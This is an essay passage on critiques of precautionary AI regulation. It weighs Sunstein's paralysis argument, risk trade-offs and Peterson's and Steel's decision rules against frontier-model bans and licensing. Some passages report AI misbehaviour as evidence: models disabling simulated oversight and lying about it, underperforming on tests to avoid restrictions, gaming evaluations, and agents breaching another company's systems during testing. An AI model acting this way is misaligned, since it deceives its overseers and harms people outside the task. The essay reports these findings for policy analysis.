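# Critiques of precautionary AI policy when no concrete warning exists

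## What precaution means, and what counts as a concrete warning

Precautionary AI policy means restricting artificial intelligence, or placing duties on the companies that build it, to prevent harms that nobody has yet shown to be coming. The idea comes from environmental law, where regulators often had to decide what to do about a suspect chemical years before scientists could prove it harmful. A government might fear, for instance, that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) will help someone build a biological weapon or escape human control. It has no specific evidence that either is about to happen, but it still has to decide what to do, because leaving the technology alone is also a decision. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with contributions from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this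 the "evidence dilemma", because a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave its population exposed.

Two American legal scholars supply much of the case against strong forms of precaution. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who headed the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that strong precaution gives no guidance, because every option, including inaction, carries some risk. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, has written about how measures against one risk create others, and how unevenly Europe and the United States apply precaution. Their best-known work on precaution concerns health, safety and the environment. They object to one way of justifying rules, and neither opposes AI regulation as such. Defenders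 of precaution answer that a government can prepare for surprises at limited cost without holding back a whole technology, and that most of the criticism does not apply to this kind of hedging.

### The Rio and Wingspread versions

The precautionary principle is a family of rules. They all hold that lack of proof of harm is not a reason to leave a possible danger unregulated, but they differ on what a government should then do. German officials based environmental policy on a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s. By 2003, according to Sunstein, versions of the principle appeared in at least fourteen international documents.

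The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The principle is limited to those threats and measures, and a government may still decline to act for reasons other than scientific doubt.

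This is weak precaution, which says only that uncertainty does not rule out cost-effective protective measures, and Sunstein accepts it. He calls it a truism, though a useful one, since nearly a fifth of Americans in a 1998 poll agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. He also finds the European Commission's 2000 guidelines generally sensible, because under them officials should compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting.

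In 1998 around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Racine, Wisconsin, and went further than Rio by dropping its conditions about seriousness and cost. They wrote that when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, precautionary measures should follow "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and that the proponent of the activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. Sunstein's quotation stops there. The fuller text in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* also calls for an open and democratic process and an examination of all the alternatives, "including no action". The omission matters a little because a regulator who seriously examines the alternatives has to consider the downsides of a restriction.

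Sunstein notes that the weight of the Wingspread burden depends on what its bearer must show. An AI developer can show that a model passed a list of named tests, but cannot show that no serious harm can follow from a general-purpose model, since nobody can list all the uses that people will find for it. On Sunstein's account, Wiener warns that shifting the burden can lead to overregulation but still endorses the idea, because the proponent is best placed to produce the information. That reasoning applies well to AI, where developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves, as Bengio and colleagues observe.

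Strong precaution restricts an activity when harm is merely possible, usually until the activity's proponent shows it is safe. Sunstein criticizes a rule of this sort, which requires regulation even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. To avoid attacking an absurd version, he assumes the rule requires a minimal level of scientific plausibility, so one person's alarm is not enough to trigger it. Blanket precaution is strong precaution applied to a whole technology, for example through a general ban on frontier models or a licence that requires proof of safety.

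### Stewart's four types and their AI counterparts

In 2002, Richard Stewart, a law professor at New York University, classified precautionary principles by what they require. Sunstein reproduces his four types and adds others, including a disclosure version, which he illustrates with California's requirement that businesses warn people about exposure to carcinogens. Stewart was writing about environmental regulation, so the AI measures below are illustrations of how his types would apply.

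| Version | What it requires | A comparable AI measure |
|---|---|---|
| Information disclosure (Sunstein's addition) | Those who expose others to a possible risk must tell them what they know | Developers publish their safety plans and the results of dangerous-capability tests |
| Nonpreclusion | Scientific doubt about a substantial harm does not bar regulation | A duty to report serious incidents, adopted while experts still dispute the danger |
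| Margin of safety | Limits sit below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | A halt to training or release well short of the capability that evaluators consider dangerous |
| Best available technology | The activity continues with the best existing safeguards, unless its supporters show that it presents no appreciable risk | Misuse filters, monitoring and protection against theft for every frontier model |
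| Prohibitory | The activity stops, unless its supporters show that it presents no appreciable risk | A ban on training models above a set size until the developer proves safety |

The Rio Declaration belongs to the nonpreclusion type. The Wingspread Statement's burden of proof reappears in both the best-available-technology and prohibitory types. A developer who cannot meet that burden must install safeguards under the best-available-technology type and must stop under the prohibitory type.

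Sunstein infers from the list that the amount of uncertainty that triggers a precautionary rule can vary separately from the tool the regulator then uses. A legislature could require disclosure on weak evidence, or reserve a ban for strong evidence. Readers therefore can't infer much about how strict an AI law is from the label "precautionary".

The margin-of-safety type of precaution fits AI worst. A toxicologist can find the dose at which laboratory animals fall ill and set the legal limit at a fraction of it. AI evaluators have no comparable threshold. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. A regulator who stops a model short of a dangerous test score therefore cannot know how wide the margin is.

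### Risk, uncertainty, ignorance and surprise

Lack of proof can mean several things, and the differences affect which decision rule makes sense. Decision theorists speak of risk when people know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them, such as the chance that a given AI model breaks into a given computer network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, let OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra attack a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and the model got in on all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). If the runs are independent and the true success rate is *p*, the probability of twelve successes in a row is *p*¹², which is below 5 percent when *p* is below about 0.78. The true success rate is therefore very probably above 78 percent for that network under those test conditions.

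Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is a situation in which the possible outcomes are known but no probabilities can be assigned to them. Catastrophic loss of control over AI is close to this. People can describe the scenario in some detail, but Bengio and colleagues found that experts disagree about whether it is plausible, because they disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Individual experts do offer percentages, but these are personal judgements with no record of past cases behind them.

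Under ignorance, even the list of possible outcomes is missing. For example, nobody can list everything that might happen when very large numbers of AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision, deal mainly with one another. Researchers have suggested collusion and correlated failures, with little empirical evidence so far. Those two outcomes are no longer examples of ignorance because they have been identified; the term covers the outcomes nobody has thought of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents precautionary principles as one proposal for choosing under uncertainty and ignorance, where the ordinary theory of rational choice gives much less help.

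Strategic surprise is a harmful development that decision makers did not anticipate in time to prepare specifically for it. It can come from ignorance of a danger, or from a danger that everyone had identified but expected later. The Zero Energy test provided a small, harmless example of the second kind. Afterward, the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

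### What makes a warning concrete

A concrete warning is specific evidence, such as an incident, a test result or a measured trend, that a particular harm is becoming likely. It must be an observation that could have come out differently. The argument that very capable AI would be hard to control may be good, but it would have been the same ten years ago, so it is not evidence that anything has changed. Similarly, a survey of worried experts is not a concrete warning unless they are reacting to something they have measured.

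Biological weapons are a borderline case. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Such a result is weaker evidence than a finding that the models would help, so the safeguards were a voluntary precaution.

A government also has to judge what the absence of a warning is worth. Suppose officials put the chance that a model has some dangerous ability at *p*, and suppose testers would detect the ability, if present, with probability *d* and never raise a false alarm. After a clean test the chance is

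*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*].

With *p* at 10 percent and *d* at 90 percent, a clean test brings the chance down to about 1 percent. With *d* at 30 percent, it is still about 7 percent, so a clean result is less reassuring when the test is worse. These figures are invented, but the problem is real. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

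### Where the evidence stands in December 2026

The claim that no concrete warning exists is true of some AI risks but plainly false of hacking. The AI Security Institute tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, the institute estimated that this length, at 80 percent reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its estimate the previous November had been eight months. Doubling every eight months means growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means a factor of about 5.9. Newer models then exceeded the projections.

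In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute's Zero Energy test was much harder. The institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, followed many of the best practices of cyber defence, and did not plant a way in. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that both models had broken in on every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168; GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

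The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test is strong evidence of what the model can do, but much weaker evidence of what a criminal could do with the public version.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has provided evidence of actual attacks. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, although experts had not yet observed a matching rise in the exploitation of software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked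 rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The increase had apparently begun before Horne spoke, so even a specialist agency took time to recognise it. The centre also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that were easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. These reports give governments a concrete warning of more frequent and cheaper hacking, but they do not establish that a cyber catastrophe is near.

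There is less evidence for catastrophic loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. No such disaster has occurred. In laboratory studies, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about doing so, and models have scored lower on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Researchers set up these situations on purpose, and the models usually failed in basic ways or were caught. The review, which used evidence from before December 2025, concluded that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, partly because agents broke down on long tasks. The point about long tasks is now outdated, since a year later GPT-6.2 Astra was working unaided for many hours to get through a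 hardened network.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, before people halted the incident. In the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. Bengio also chaired the February review, so the two assessments are not fully independent. The panel's own first explanation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. It did not predict severe loss of control, but it declined to treat uncertainty about it as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.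 The breach is a concrete warning that agents can get out of a test and into another company's computers. Whether it is also a warning of an irreversible loss of control depends on how much we can infer about much more capable systems from one contained failure, and experts remain divided on that.

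## The argument that strong precaution forbids every option

Sunstein reaches his conclusion that strong precaution gives no guidance by applying the rule to restrictions as well as to technologies. He made the argument in his 2003 article and again in a book, *Laws of Fear* (2005). It has three steps:

1. Strong precaution forbids any step that might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative and avoiding the step is costly.
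2. In the cases that regulators argue about, regulating might cause serious harm, and so might not regulating.
3. Strong precaution therefore forbids both regulating and not regulating.

Suppose the rule permits only options that have no plausible route to serious harm. If every option open to the government has such a route, including half-measures, the rule permits none of them. Sunstein therefore objects that the rule recommends nothing, whereas the common complaint is that it makes regulators too strict. In *Precautions & nature* (2008), he wrote that the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates".

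The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of strong precaution has to reject one of them. The Wingspread Statement applies to an "activity" that raises threats of harm, and a statute is not obviously an activity. If the rule covers technologies but not the laws that restrain them, it requires restriction and the contradiction disappears. But then deaths caused by a bad drug count and deaths caused by the late arrival of a good one don't, which is odd.

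According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen John holds that a government's duty not to harm its population is stronger than its duty to do good, so a regulatory decision that leads to harm is worse than one that leads to a missed benefit. This is a reasonable defense of precaution when a restriction only delays something useful. But when the restriction itself puts people in danger, the stronger duty counts against it.

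### How a precaution can cost lives

Sunstein first supports the second premise by pointing to lost benefits. When a government requires long testing before approving a medicine, it protects patients from harmful drugs but also delays useful ones, and some people who need them die waiting. This delay is usually called the drug lag. Sunstein asks whether long testing or quick approval is the precautionary choice, without arguing that regulators test too much. Strong precaution cannot settle the question, because people may die either way.

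A restriction can also create or increase a danger. Sunstein calls these dangers substitute risks, and Wiener has studied them in detail as countervailing risks. Sunstein's main example is arsenic in American drinking water. The legal limit was 50 parts per billion, and in 2001 the new Bush administration had to decide what to do about a Clinton-era plan to lower it to 10. The lower limit would cost over $200 million a year and save an estimated 5 to 112 lives a year, or about $1.8 million to $40 million per life saved.

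Besides costing money, a strict limit might expose some people to more arsenic. Christine Todd Whitman, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, said that in parts of the West and Midwest, where natural arsenic can exceed 700 parts per billion, the cost of cleaning the water had forced some water companies to close. Their customers then dug wells and drank water that was even worse. Sunstein doesn't say how many people this would affect, but strong precaution requires only a plausible possibility of harm.

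He then extends the point to any expensive rule. Richer people tend to be healthier, so a rule that lowers incomes may cause deaths. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, cites estimates that a regulation causes one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million it costs. A $200 million arsenic rule would then cause about 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. On the middle estimate, it would have to prevent at least 14 deaths a year to save lives overall, and it might not, since the range is 5 to 112 deaths prevented.

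This is the weakest part of the case. Sunstein admits that researchers dispute both the size of the effect and how it works, and says only that reasonable people believe in it. A defender of precaution could exclude the effect by setting a slightly higher standard of plausibility. Lost benefits and substitute risks would remain, and the evidence for them in particular cases is often much better.

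### A ban on training more capable AI

Suppose a legislature bans the training of any model more capable than today's best until the developer proves it is safe. The ban might prevent an AI-assisted biological attack, a permanent loss of control over AI agents, or a further increase in automated hacking. Strong precaution requires only that a harm be plausible, and all three are.

The ban might also do great harm. The philosopher Rush Stewart uses almost this case to illustrate severe uncertainty in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024). Stewart writes that slowing AI research might help to stave off human extinction, or it might delay large improvements in the lives of millions of people. The second possibility is the drug lag on a larger scale. If the next model would have helped researchers find a treatment two years earlier, the patients whom the treatment would have saved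 in those two years die because of the ban.

A ban could also create substitute risks. Developers might move to a country without one, or continue in secret, where nobody outside the project could test their models. Companies that could no longer train better models might run many more copies of existing ones with less supervision. AI-assisted attacks are already rising, and attackers would keep the models they have while defenders would go without better tools for finding flaws. These risks are conjectures, but so are most of the harms that would justify the ban, and strong precaution applies the same low standard to both.

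Strong precaution does not weigh the size of harms once they are serious enough to trigger it, so it cannot favor the ban on the grounds that extinction is far worse than a delayed medicine, even though that may be a good reason to support the ban. Comparing sizes also would not settle the matter if the ban could itself lead to catastrophe. Suppose, using invented figures, that the ban cuts the chance of a catastrophe caused by law-abiding developers from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, but raises the chance of one caused by secret projects from 1 percent to 2 percent. The total falls from roughly 3 percent to 2.5 percent. If the chance from secret projects rises to 3 percent instead, the total rises to 3.5 percent. A sensible government would want to know which case is closer to the truth, but the answer makes no difference under strong precaution.

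Some defenders say that Sunstein is attacking a straw man. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall makes this reply by arguing that Sunstein silently assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. The first objection is partly fair. Most official versions mention serious harm, and a rule limited to catastrophes would not apply to a few badly sited wells. That limit helps less with AI, because people can describe catastrophes that might follow from either acting or not acting.

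Sunstein's argument requires only that both risks be large enough to trigger the rule, so the complaint that they aren't equal doesn't refute it. Somebody who supports a ban because the dangers of AI are far greater than the dangers of the ban may well be right, but that person has compared the two, which is what Sunstein wants governments to do.

### Why the principle still seems to guide people

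Hardly anyone who invokes strong precaution feels paralysed by it. Sunstein argues this is because people look at only some of the risks they face, and he identifies five habits of thought that determine which ones.

One is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losing something more than one likes gaining the same thing. In the classic experiments, people who had been given a mug or a pair of binoculars valued it far more than people who had not. A death caused by a new technology feels like a loss, while a cure that never arrives feels like only a missed gain. People also tolerate familiar dangers, such as driving, more readily than new ones of the same size.

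Many people also believe that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human interference. Sunstein cites a survey in which 85 percent of toxicologists rejected the idea that natural chemicals are generally less harmful than synthetic ones. This part of the explanation fits AI least well because AI has no natural counterpart. The nearest equivalent is the assumption that the world is safe if left as it is, which is not true for someone with an incurable disease.

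People also rely on the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people lists of well-known men and women, and people thought each list contained more of whichever sex was more famous on it. Arsenic is a famous poison, so people think of its dangers at once, but they don't as readily think of a household digging a well to avoid a higher water bill.

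Strong emotion can make people ignore probability almost completely. In an experiment that Sunstein describes, people said how much they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1 percent and $18 when it was 99 percent. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the same change in probability raised the median only from $7 to $10.

Sunstein considers the last habit, system neglect, the most important. People tend to fix one problem without asking what else the fix will change. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked volunteers to improve life in a simulated region, and many of them, including highly educated ones, caused disasters. They added cattle, for example, and caused overgrazing. The few who did well took small, reversible steps or worked out the wider effects first. In another of Sunstein's examples, parents in New York City demanded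 that asbestos be removed from schools, although a child's cancer risk from it was about a third of the risk of being struck by lightning. The parents changed their minds when the work closed the schools for weeks.

This explains why people might believe that an empty rule gives guidance, but it doesn't refute the principle. The three-step argument still has to show that the rule is empty. People can also reach a correct conclusion through a bias. Sunstein, for example, thinks that probability neglect contributes to public demand for controls on greenhouse gases, but also that the facts seem to justify such controls.

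Some biases also make people too relaxed. Sunstein mentions short-sightedness, unrealistic optimism and the wish to avoid anxiety. Availability can have this effect too, because people who have not seen a recent flood are much less likely to buy flood insurance. Where no AI catastrophe has occurred, we should expect availability to produce too little concern about one, except among people who have vivid films in mind. A defender could therefore recommend precaution as a corrective. Sunstein accepts that this is plausible in some settings, but answers that the interests that precaution would harm may be just as easy to overlook. That seems right for AI, since neither the patients who would benefit from a future drug nor the victims of a future accident know who they are.

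### Peterson's theorem

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson tried to prove that precaution is incoherent in a stricter sense. He imagined a decision maker who can say that one outcome is likelier than another but cannot attach numbers, and who regards some outcomes as "fatal". The word only marks a cut-off below which outcomes are unacceptably bad. As Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, explains, Peterson's stronger theorem shows that nobody can satisfy these four conditions together:

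- **Precaution:** if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, prefer the other, as long as the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- **Trade-offs:** if a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good but nonfatal one more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome makes up for this exactly. (Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.)
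- **Dominance:** if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
- **Ordering:** the decision maker can rank all the acts, and anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

Boyer-Kassem illustrates the conflict with a numerical example adapted from the philosopher Daniel Steel. Suppose that only the worst of the four outcomes below is fatal.

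| | Gain of 10 | Gain of 5 | Loss of 5 | Loss of 10 (fatal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Act B | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

Moving from A to B shifts ten percentage points from the best outcome to the second best, which lowers the average by 0.5. It also shifts ten points from the fatal outcome to the lesser loss, which raises the average by 0.5. Someone who accepts this as an exact trade-off is indifferent between the acts. But if 15 percent counts as sufficiently less than 25 percent, the precaution condition requires a preference for B, which contradicts that indifference.

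Peterson criticises a different rule from the one Sunstein criticises. Peterson's precaution condition compares two acts and picks the one less likely to be fatal, so it gives guidance. It would favour an AI ban whenever the ban made catastrophe sufficiently less likely. A defender of precaution can therefore avoid Sunstein's objection that precaution forbids every option by comparing likelihoods, but then has to answer Peterson's objection.

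Boyer-Kassem accepts that the proof is valid but disputes its assumptions. His best objection is to the trade-off condition, which Peterson introduced for this theorem and which is not a standard part of decision theory. Peterson describes the intuition behind precaution as the belief that some outcomes are so bad that we should avoid them even if that means giving up enormous benefits. Anyone who believes that has already rejected exact trade-offs between fatal and ordinary outcomes, so the contradiction is unsurprising. But a government that rejected such trade-offs would have to give up any amount of ordinary benefit from AI for any sufficient cut in the chance of catastrophe.

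Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's condition compares acts only by their single most likely fatal outcome. In his example, a repair team must fix a leak of unknown nature in a nuclear plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that method X kills the team in any of five scenarios, each with a probability of about 8 percent, while method Y kills it in one scenario with a probability of 20 percent. The total risk is 40 percent with X and 20 percent with Y, so any cautious person would choose Y. Under Peterson's condition, however, the team compares 8 percent with 20 percent and must choose X. If the engineers describe the five scenarios as one, the team must choose Y. A rule whose result depends on how people divide up the possibilities is a poor statement of precaution, and the objection matters for AI because catastrophe could come about in many separate ways.

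Another objection is that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, but many people think precaution is most useful under ignorance, when no such list exists. Stewart replies that the principle has no interesting use unless someone can specify the relevant outcomes at least roughly. That seems right for a ban, since a legislature has to say what it is trying to prevent.

Stewart also proved stronger versions of Peterson's results, including one for a simpler precautionary rule under which two acts are equally acceptable if they are equally likely to be fatal. This rule conflicts with the idea that, other things being equal, it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely. If two AI policies carry the same risk of catastrophe but one is more likely to improve medical care, the rule allows either, while common sense allows only the better one. The proof works even if people cannot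 rank all their values or compare all the probabilities. Stewart acknowledges that a defender can avoid this result by using ordinary benefits to break ties. His separate result for the rule that Boyer-Kassem discusses uses a much weaker condition about trade-offs, so saying that some values cannot be compared is no longer enough to answer it.

The formal dispute has therefore not refuted precaution in general. Peterson himself allows that precaution may guide what officials believe or how they go about deciding. Boyer-Kassem only conjectures that a coherent precautionary rule for choosing between policies is possible, and says that it would have to take into account all the fatal outcomes of each act, including how likely and how bad they are.

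### Weak, rebuilt and consistent versions

The argument does not apply to weak precaution, which forbids nothing. To put weak precaution into practice, Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. He also accepts low-cost steps against uncertain dangers, provided they do not cause much public fear. In another chapter of *Laws of Fear*, he accepts a worst-case rule for some potential catastrophes.

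This leaves defenders with a choice between weak precaution, which looks too obvious to matter, and strong precaution, which contradicts itself. The charge against weak precaution is overstated. Sunstein himself points out that scientific doubt, some of it manufactured by tobacco companies, held back action against smoking, so a rule against using doubt in this way would have had some effect. But it would not have settled whether a government should tax, label or ban cigarettes.

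In *Cost-Benefit Analysis versus the Precautionary Principle* (2006), the law professors Gregory Mandel and James Thuo Gathii agree that Sunstein's critique has merit but find his own proposals deficient. They argue that he does not solve the known problems of cost-benefit analysis, or show how to put democratic deliberation into practice and bring social values into decisions about threats. They recommend a reconceived precautionary principle that would survive his criticism. Their objections to Sunstein's alternative may be sound, but they don't defend the strong version of the principle, since a government can reject both that version and his alternative. Sunstein's answer to any such revision is that the more it removes the paralysis, the more the principle resembles ordinary weighing of costs and benefits.

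Daniel Steel's version is the best test of whether that is true. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Steel complained that nobody had yet answered the dilemma adequately. His answer is a template with three blanks: a kind of harm, a standard of knowledge and a precaution. One way to fill them in is that if an activity could lead to catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism, the government should phase it out or restrict it heavily.

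The choices must then be proportional, which means passing two tests. A precaution fails the consistency test if the harm and standard of knowledge used to justify it would also count against it. Under the efficiency test, the government picks the least costly of the precautions that pass. Steel's procedure starts from a safety target, which should prevent a cheap but useless measure from being chosen. The government then adopts the least demanding standard of knowledge under which the rule does not contradict itself.

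Steel uses the example of climate change, which he argues could be a catastrophe because it could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would reduce the world's economic output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050, which he does not consider a catastrophe. His rule therefore recommends the tax and does not recommend against it. Unlike cost-benefit analysis, the rule does not require anyone to put a probability on the catastrophe or a price on the lives. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* accordingly counts Steel's rule among those that can conflict with the results of a standard cost-benefit analysis.

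We can apply the same test to AI measures. Suppose the harm is an event that kills a million people, and the standard of knowledge is a scientifically plausible mechanism. A permanent ban passes only if there is no plausible mechanism by which it would lead to such an event. It seems to fail, because it could push development into secret projects with poor safety testing. Its supporters could demand more evidence, such as experimental support for each step in the mechanism. That might remove the objection about secret projects, but it might also remove much of the case for the ban, since researchers have demonstrated only some of the steps towards catastrophic loss of control. A duty to report serious incidents passes easily, because it is hard to see how reporting could cause deaths on that scale.

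A philosopher who reviewed Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that Steel relies on clear examples and never defines "catastrophe." The lack of a definition matters in practice for AI policy. If a ban delayed medical progress by ten years and 100,000 more people died in each of those years, a million more people would die in total. Some people would call that a catastrophe and others would call it slow progress, and Steel's test gives opposite results depending on who is right.

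The reviewer also worried about double counting, because Steel wants precaution in the science as well as in the decision. Suppose cautious evaluators report that they cannot rule out that a model would help someone build a biological weapon. If a regulator then treats the report as a finding of danger and adds a margin for caution, the same doubt counts twice. An AI law could avoid this by requiring evaluators to report their best estimate and their uncertainty separately.

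### Which AI measures the argument reaches

Sunstein's argument defeats the case for a ban on more capable AI if the only reason for the ban is that catastrophe is possible. It also defeats the case for requiring proof of safety for a licence on the same grounds, because no developer could supply the proof, so the licence would amount to a ban. A licence that requires a model to pass specified tests is different, because a developer can meet the requirement and the government can compare the cost of the tests with the problems they are likely to find.

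A ban could still be the right policy if it would greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe, other countries would join it and the lost benefits would be bearable. Sunstein's argument does not refute a case made on these grounds, because that case considers the risks of the ban as well as the risks of AI. A short pause is easier to defend in this way than a permanent ban, because it delays benefits for less time and a government can end it if it does more harm than expected.

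Disclosure rules and incident reporting need only weak precaution, so the argument does not refute them. The same is true of requirements for the best available safeguards, as long as their supporters admit the drawbacks. For instance, a filter that blocks hacking advice may also block requests from a hospital's security staff. Rules against AI-assisted hacking hardly depend on precaution, since there is already a concrete warning.

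The argument also applies to people who want no AI laws. A legislator who opposes every restriction because it might delay a cure, or let a rival country take the lead, is treating a merely possible harm as decisive, just as a supporter of a ban does. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed replacing precaution with "resilience", arguing that nature and society can absorb even strong shocks. Sunstein also rejected this principle, replying that some systems are resilient and many are not, and that a general preference for inaction can also lead to deadly mistakes.

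## The harms and costs that precautionary rules create

Sunstein's point that a restriction might do harm leaves open how much harm a government should expect. Wiener and the risk analyst John Graham developed a method for estimating it. In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), they advised regulators to name the danger they want to reduce (the target risk) and then look for dangers the rule itself might create (countervailing risks).

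*Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) compares risk regulation to medicine. A Harvard team studied over 30,000 records from more than 50 hospitals in New York State and found iatrogenic injuries, meaning injuries caused by medical care, in 3.7 percent of hospital stays. About 14 percent of these injuries were fatal, which suggested over 150,000 deaths a year across the United States. Few people would conclude that hospitals should close. Similarly, Wiener thought that three decades of risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm, but that regulators could do much better by paying attention to side effects.

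### Four kinds of side effect

Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the type of harm changes and whether different people suffer it.

| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same type of harm** | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| **Different type of harm** | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

Airbags illustrate the top row. By 1997, according to the American road safety regulator, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. That is an offset, because the people saved and the people killed were all drivers. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, which is largely a transfer of risk from adults to children. Banning one pesticide leads to risk substitution if farmers switch to another that harms the same consumers in a different way. Removing asbestos from a school can lead to risk transformation, because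 it protects pupils from cancer but may injure the workers who take it out.

Now suppose a country forbids the release of any new frontier model until an agency licenses it, and the target risk is AI-assisted hacking of that country's residents and companies. The rule could have side effects of all four kinds:

| Category | Possible side effect of the licensing rule |
|---|---|
| Offset | Hospitals and banks wait longer for models that find flaws in their software, so criminals using older models break in more often |
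| Transfer | Developers release their models abroad first, and criminals use them against people in countries with weaker defences |
| Substitution | Residents fall ill or die because researchers get a model that would have sped up drug development a year late |
| Transformation | A developer moves its data centres to a country that burns more coal, and people living near the power stations breathe dirtier air |

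These are conjectures, and a regulator would need evidence before giving them much weight. Wiener has the same reservation about his own examples and expects that some are exaggerated. He adds that only the change in risk counts. If a worker who removes asbestos would otherwise have had another dangerous job, the countervailing risk is the difference in risk between the two jobs. Similarly, the coal smoke counts against the licensing rule only if the rule caused the developer to build abroad.

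The categories are useful because they call for different judgements. In an offset, a rule reduces and creates the same harm for the same people, so an agency can subtract one amount from the other. In a substitution, the agency has to compare unlike harms, such as a stolen bank balance and a late cancer drug. In a transfer, it must decide whether it may protect its own citizens by exposing foreigners to the same danger, and estimating the total harm will not settle that question. A transformation raises both problems because the new harm is of a different kind and falls on different people.

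Graham and Wiener attribute the neglect of side effects mainly to how governments divide their work. An agency with a narrow mission gets the blame for failures within that mission, and the people its rules harm often have no voice there. An AI licensing office would hear at once if criminals used a licensed model to hack a hospital, but it would probably never hear from a patient whose drug its rules had delayed. The risks that get attention also vary from place to place. Wiener (2003), in *Whose Precaution After All?*, argued that Europe is not simply more cautious than the United States. Europe was stricter about genetically modified food and hormones in beef, while the United States was stricter about fine-particle air pollution and mad cow disease in donated blood.

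An agency that tried to trace every consequence of a rule would never finish. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, suggests studying a further side effect only when the likely improvement in the decision is worth the cost and delay of the research. For the licensing rule, that would probably mean studying how long reviews take and what defenders lose while they wait, and leaving out the coal smoke until someone has a reason to think its harm is large.

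### Measures that reduce several risks at once

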